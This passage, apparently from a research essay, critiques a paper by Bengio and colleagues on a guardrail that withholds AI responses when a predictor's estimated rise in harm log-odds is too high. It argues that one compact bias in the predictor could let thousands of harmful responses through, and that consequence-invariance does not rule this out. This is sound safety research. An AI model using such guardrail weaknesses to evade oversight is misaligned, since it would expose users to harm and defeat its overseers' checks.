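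A compact criterion would make the mistakes dependent. Suppose each harmful response actually raises the log-odds of harm by 5, and the guardrail withholds any response with a predicted rise above 2. A network that gives evidence a weight of 0.21, like Dasgupta's small urn networks after training on strong priors, would predict a rise of only 1.05 and release all 10,000 responses. If one network in a thousand had this fault, which requires no goals or planning in any part of the network, R would be closer to one in a thousand than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

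Training should remove such a fault on common questions, where the fault raises the loss. Bengio and colleagues require that questions about harm get a minimum share of the training weight. This helps, but the requirement applies to these questions as a group, so unusual ones can still have almost no weight. The accuracy argument rests on a stronger assumption, that the network converges to the posterior on the questions users will actually ask, but it still allows for overconfident answers to rare questions after any finite amount of training.

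The paper's appendix describes the same weakness geometrically. Dangerous networks may no longer be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where the network can change a lot with little effect on the loss, as errors on rare observations do.

The appendix also suggests starting training with all outputs near 50%, on the grounds that a harm is missed only when the network gives it a probability far below that. This would suit a guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm. But the guardrail in the paper compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer. If the network gave about 50% for everything, there would be almost no difference between the two, and the guardrail would withhold nothing.

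### What training without consequences rules out

Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training never uses the effects of the network's answers as a signal, a property they call consequence-invariance. Nothing in training therefore directly favours dangerous networks over others with the same loss. They give the same reply to the objection that an inner optimizer, a learned part of the network that pursues its own objective, might emerge. Whatever its origin, such an optimizer would still have to produce the same rare pattern of mistakes.

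An example in the paper shows what consequence invariance can and cannot exclude. A number z moves up or down one step at a time. Its chance of moving up equals the announced prediction, as long as that lies between 25% and 75%, so any prediction in this range is accurate once announced. A consequence-invariant predictor could not steer z towards 5 from both sides, because it has to treat positive and negative values as mirror images. It could, however, steer z towards zero from both sides, since that rule is symmetric around zero.

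Many of the errors that researchers have measured or predicted in amortized networks are consistent with consequence-invariance. Clipping and drift towards a constant output, for example, both pull large positive and negative readings towards the middle. Consequence-invariance is therefore better evidence against a preference for a particular outcome than against a compact bias, and a compact bias may be enough to defeat a guardrail.

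Rarity before training is also weak evidence of what training produces, since useful trained networks of any kind are rare among random ones. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, similarly claims that functions that behave like agents make up a vanishingly small share of all functions, yet are likely to emerge when developers train large models. This claim concerns modern models in general, not networks trained towards a posterior on fixed data, so it does not contradict the argument for a small C, but it does show why a small R is not enough.

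Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could refute their assumptions. Developers would train many networks from different starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. They could also check whether quantities available to the optimizer, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks in one group would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is, because the search might have missed them. Measuring D on the guardrail's questions would make the search more informative because it could show whether thousands of misjudged responses share a single cause.
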